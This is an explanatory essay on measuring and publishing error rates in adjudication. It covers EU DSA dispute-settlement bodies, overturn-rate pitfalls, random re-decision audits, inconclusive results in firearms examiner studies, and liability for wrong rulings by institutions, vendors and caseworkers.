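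Any standard of proof below certainty produces some reasonable mistakes. If 100 claims are each 70% likely to be true and the standard is 50%, the adjudicator should accept them all, and about 30 will be false.

An appeal should correct a wrong result even if no one was at fault. The appeal decision should state why the result changed, which could be new evidence, a different reading of the same evidence, a procedural mistake or the institution's failure to defend its ruling. Disciplining the caseworker in the March case would only teach staff to delay decisions. People who know how a case turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so the reviewer should assess the original ruling before reading anything that arrived later.

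### Europe's out-of-court appeals

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets people in the EU take a dispute with an online platform to a certified independent body. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues count nine such bodies in eight countries. Some of the writers work for one of these bodies, User Rights in Berlin, and the rest work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice. Users pay little or nothing, and platforms cover the costs. The rulings are not binding, but platforms must engage with the process in good faith.

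Appeals Centre Europe, based in Ireland, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 were within its scope and contained enough information. The centre asks the platform for the disputed content, and if the platform does not provide it within 30 days, the centre may rule for the user by default. Its decisions took 65 days on average.

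| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after review | 1,714 | 16.7% |
| Upheld after review | 1,193 | 11.6% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 71.7% |

The centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could review. The figure rises to 88% if default decisions, which the centre made without seeing the content, also count as overturned. The default rule is still sensible, because without it a platform could defeat any appeal by withholding the evidence.

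A win by default does the user little good if the platform ignores it too. The centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. Platforms may also ignore decisions made after a full review. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil-society groups, about two thirds of them in the groups' favour, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. A representative of the centre gave a higher figure in an interview for Gazeta Prawna's *Przybywa skarg na działania platform, pozasądowy organ ma pomóc*, saying that platforms carried out about half of its decisions in 2025. The centre admits that it does not get consistent data.

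User Rights tracks compliance more closely. Eder and colleagues report that the final outcome matched its ruling in 64.9% of cases overall, nearly 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and fewer than 7% at Meta.

A platform that ignores a ruling faces no automatic penalty. The user can still go to court, and can present a reasoned decision there if the body was able to review the content. Platforms must also publish the share of rulings they implement, which regulators can compare with the bodies' own figures. In Germany, the regulator's investigations in 2025 focused on inadequate reporting tools, statements of reasons and complaint systems, according to Bundesnetzagentur (2026). Publicity may work faster than courts or regulators.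 *Meta repeatedly snubs EU body over Facebook and Instagram user bans*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, notes that Meta frequently lifted bans when the BBC raised individual cases.

YouTube objected that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two have since made a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun sending the centre content. X has sued the centre in Ireland, The Currency reported. The centre's representative told Gazeta Prawna that X accuses the centre of defamation and of misleading users about its powers.

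### Why overturn rates mislead

People choose which decisions to dispute, so the centre's 59% overturn rate does not show that platforms get most of their decisions wrong. Where users complained that a platform had left harmful content up, the centre overturned 63% of the decisions it reviewed. About two thirds of those decisions concerned hate speech, and the centre overturned 70% of these, compared with 48% of the rest. Specialist groups that know the platforms' rules reported much of the hate speech, and one of them, the Slovak association digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed cases. Without these groups' complaints, the overall rate would probably have been lower, even if platforms had moderated in the same way.

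The figure is different again for the platforms' own appeal systems. According to the European Commission, users have challenged 165 million moderation decisions through these systems since the Act began to apply, and platforms reversed 30% of them. An outside body often sees only the decisions that a platform has already declined to reverse.

Overturn rates can even rank two institutions the wrong way round. In this invented example, every appeal reaches the right answer.

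| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong refusals appealed | 25 | 20 |
| Correct refusals appealed | 25 | 80 |
| Overturn rate | 50% | 20% |

Agency B is wrong four times as often but looks better, perhaps because its letters are so unclear that people with good cases don't realise they have them. Neither agency will find out from appeals whom it wrongly paid, since those people have no reason to complain.

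An agency can also lower its overturn rate by conceding strong appeals before anyone rules on them. Early concessions help appellants, and 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases ended that way, but a published overturn rate has to include them.

### Deciding a random sample again

To estimate its real error rate, an institution has to choose the cases itself, at random, and have people decide them afresh.

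1. Draw the sample from all final rulings, including automated ones, approvals, and cases that nobody appealed.
2. Remove the ruling, the machine's verdict and everyone's reasons, along with any evidence that arrived after the ruling.
3. Have two people who took no part in the case decide it separately, under the same standard and burden of proof. They may answer that the claim is not proved.
4. If they differ, have a third person decide, still without seeing the first ruling.
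5. Show the reviewers any later evidence and ask again.

The answers given before step 5 test whether the original ruling was reasonable, and those given at step 5 come closer to testing whether it was right. If a refusal in the sample proves wrong, the institution should reopen the case.

Hiding the first ruling matters for the same reason as hiding a machine's verdict.

The new reviewers make mistakes too, so a simple count of disagreements can overstate the error rate. Let x be the true error rate, e each reviewer's error rate and d the share of cases in which one reviewer disagrees with the original ruling. For yes-or-no questions with independent errors,

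d = x(1 − e) + (1 − x)e

which rearranges to

x = (d − e) / (1 − 2e).

If reviewers err 5% of the time and disagree with 14% of the rulings, the true error rate of the rulings is (0.14 − 0.05) / (1 − 2 × 0.05), or 10%. The reviewers' own error rate can be estimated from how often they disagree with each other, because two people who each err 5% of the time will differ on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of cases. With a sample of 400, the true error rate of the rulings could plausibly be from about 6% to 14%, so a small improvement from one year to the next may be chance. The formula also misses mistakes that the reviewers share with the original adjudicator.

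An institution can sample extra cases from a small group if it weights each group's error rate by its share of all cases. Suppose software decides 9,000 cases and people decide 1,000. Samples of 300 from each show error rates of 3% and 12%. The overall rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 12%, or 3.9%, whereas a simple average would give 7.5%.

### Three error rates from one set of answers

Auditors also have to decide how to count "inconclusive" answers. Suppose an examiner compares 100 pairs of items that came from different sources. The examiner wrongly declares one match, correctly excludes 49 pairs and calls 50 inconclusive.

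| Treatment of inconclusives | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 1 / 100 | 1% |
| Leave them out | 1 / 50 | 2% |
| Count them as errors | 51 / 100 | 51% |

American courts face the choice of how to count inconclusive results with firearms evidence. Examiners compare the marks a gun leaves on bullets and on cartridge cases, the metal shells that hold the powder. They may conclude that the same gun made the marks (identification), that different guns did (elimination), or that the comparison is inconclusive. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* explains that, under the US Supreme Court's *Daubert* opinion, judges should ordinarily consider a technique's known or potential error rate before admitting expert evidence. The rule for counting inconclusive results can affect that rate, and therefore what a jury hears.

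The FBI ran Ames II, the largest test of firearms examiners, with the government's Ames Laboratory. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports 8,640 comparisons by 173 volunteers. The examiners could choose among three kinds of inconclusive answer, depending on whether the fine marks partly agreed, showed nothing useful or partly disagreed. The results below are for cartridge cases and exclude the few comparisons that examiners found unsuitable or did not record properly.

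| Examiner's answer | Same gun (1,420 pairs) | Different guns (2,835 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 1,056 (74.4%) | 26 (0.9%) |
| Inconclusive, partial agreement | 177 (12.5%) | 177 (6.2%) |
| Inconclusive, nothing useful | 140 (9.9%) | 637 (22.5%) |
| Inconclusive, partial disagreement | 22 (1.5%) | 620 (21.9%) |
| Elimination | 25 (1.8%) | 1,375 (48.5%) |

For pairs from different guns, the error rate is 0.9%, 1.9% or 51.5% under the three rules. The FBI researchers use the first rule, as studies of this kind almost always do, according to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022).

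### The case for and against the FBI's figure

Monson and colleagues argue that an inconclusive answer cannot be an error because the examiner has made no claim about whether the items match. Damage, dirt or corrosion can leave too few marks for anyone to decide, and an examiner who then declines to guess protects defendants from false identifications. Counting such answers with the false matches would mislead a court about how often examiners link the wrong gun to a crime. Monson and colleagues also chose guns and ammunition that mark poorly, so they expect errors to be rarer in ordinary casework.

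The critics reply that examiners decide for themselves which comparisons to leave unanswered. Albright and Scurich (2024) note in *A call for open science in forensics* that well over 40% of the answers were inconclusive. They think the low error rate mostly reflects good performance on comparisons that examiners found easy. *How to make better forensic decisions* makes the same point with two thresholds. An examiner answers only when the similarity is very high or very low. Widening the gap between the thresholds makes the examiner look more accurate without any gain in skill, and an examiner who called every pair inconclusive would have an error rate of zero.

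Albright and Scurich also object that the examiners volunteered and many dropped out, so those who remained may not be typical. Some pairs from different guns differed in features that make them very easy to eliminate, although the researchers had said that none did. As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 of the 2,835 pairs had been this easy and had produced no false matches, the false-match rate on the harder pairs would have been 1.4%, compared with 0.9% overall. Examiners who saw the same items again often gave a different answer. Officials also resisted releasing the full data for three years while prosecutors cited the summary figures in court. The published paper includes anonymised results for the accuracy tests, but the critics want the individual responses from every part of the study.

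A study of handwriting examiners prompted a similar argument. Kukucka criticized its researchers for in effect counting inconclusives as correct. The researchers answered in *Reply to Kukucka* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) that they had not counted them as correct when they calculated the rates of correct answers. Both descriptions fit the invented example. The 50 inconclusives keep the error rate down to 1%, just as correct answers would, but they also keep the rate of correct exclusions down to 49%, so a court needs both figures to understand the result.

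Another proposal is to count an inconclusive decision as a mistake only if a group of experts would have reached a conclusion. Monson and colleagues object that experts in such groups often disagree. In one study, 13 firearms examiners were unanimous on only 7 of 20 comparisons. In a palm-print study, examiners made 45 identifications that contradicted a group consensus that the prints came from different people, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of those cases. Panels that re-decide old cases could make similar errors.

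*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (2024), by Swofford, Lund and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST, offers the most useful approach. It separates two questions that a single error rate combines: whether the examiner followed the method, and how well the method distinguishes matches from non-matches. An examiner who calls faint marks inconclusive may have followed the method perfectly, even though it failed to settle whether they matched.

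For the second question, they would give the court the full table of results, as *Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings* recounts in its reply. The court can then compare how often examiners give each answer when the items match and when they don't. In Ames II, examiners declared an identification about 81 times as often for pairs from the same gun as for pairs from different guns. They chose "inconclusive, partial disagreement" about 14 times as often for pairs from different guns as for pairs from the same gun, so that answer is fairly strong evidence in the defendant's favour. A jury that hears only the word "inconclusive" could easily treat it as neutral.

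These ratios come from one study, so its flaws affect them. Also, 7% of the examiners worked under laboratory policies that let them avoid eliminating a gun on fine marks alone, which probably increased the number of inconclusive results for pairs from different guns. Errors were unevenly spread among examiners. About 80% made none on cartridge cases, while one wrongly matched 3 of 11 pairs from different guns. A defendant would reasonably want to know the record of the examiner in the case, although a few dozen comparisons would give only a rough estimate of that examiner's error rate.

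Laboratories can also check inconclusive results one by one. *Blind testing in firearms* describes a quality programme in which the examiner must explain an inconclusive result in the case record and a second examiner verifies the result. A benefit agency could do the same whenever a verifier or a caseworker leaves a claim unsettled.

### What to publish

Outsiders can judge a procedure from a short set of figures if the institution publishes the counts behind them. The error rates should come from the random sample, not from appeals.

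| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Wrong acceptances | False claims accepted, as a share of all false claims in the sample |
| Wrong rejections | True claims rejected, as a share of all true claims in the sample |
| Inconclusive rate | Share of claims left unsettled, shown separately for true claims, false claims and those the reviewers could not settle |
| Override rate | Share of machine verdicts that a person changed |
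| Accuracy of overrides | Share of sampled overrides that reviewers who can't see either answer agree with |
| Differences between groups | Each of the figures above for each group, with the number of cases |
| Delay | Median time to a final ruling, and the time that the slowest tenth exceed |

Institutions often check for one type of error more closely than the other. *The Neglected Error* (2024) argues for testing firearms eliminations as well as identifications. In the Ames II study, examiners comparing cartridge cases wrongly eliminated 1.8% of matching pairs, about twice the rate of false matches. A wrong elimination can clear a guilty person or lead investigators to an innocent one.

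Overall rates can hide a badly treated group. If an agency wrongly rejects 4% of 900 valid claims in the country's main language and 14% of 100 valid claims in other languages, it wrongly rejects 5% of valid claims overall. Groups can also differ in how often their cases are inconclusive, for instance because people with irregular work have fewer standard documents. Ten sampled cases from a group are too few for a firm conclusion either way, so auditors may need to sample more.

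Average delays are misleading in a similar way. If 90 cases take ten days each and ten take 200 days each, the average is 29 days, although no case took close to 29 days.

### Who answers for an error

A person harmed by a wrong ruling should not have to work out whether the software, the workload or the caseworker caused it. The institution chose all three, so it should correct the ruling, pay any compensation and then recover what it can from others. A Canadian tribunal took this view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and ordered it to pay about C$800.

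The vendor answers mostly to the institution, through their contract. That contract should require the vendor to meet an agreed error rate on the institution's own test cases, announce model changes before they take effect, and hand over records when someone appeals. Without such terms, the vendor's contribution may depend on goodwill. Fujitsu told British MPs in January 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute to compensation for the Horizon victims, years after the Court of Appeal had begun quashing convictions.

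A harmed person can sometimes take action against the vendor directly. New EU product liability rules, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a purely financial loss such as a wrongly refused benefit. Under the SCHUFA ruling, data-protection law can also treat a vendor as the decision-maker if a customer relies decisively on the vendor's score.

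The signatory's accountability varies by profession. Judges generally can't be sued over their rulings, so that fear of a lawsuit doesn't influence them. Appeals correct their mistakes. Auditors can face lawsuits and professional discipline. A caseworker should answer to the employer only for what they could see and had the power to change. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled.

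When a caseworker has signed a false finding of fraud, responsibility should depend on what caused the error. If the vendor changed the model without telling the agency, and the change caused the error, the vendor should reimburse the agency. If the agency allowed only three minutes for the review, it should bear the cost. If the caseworker had an hour and ignored a payslip on the first page, discipline may be fair. When more than one party was at fault, the agency should pay the applicant first and settle each party's share afterwards.
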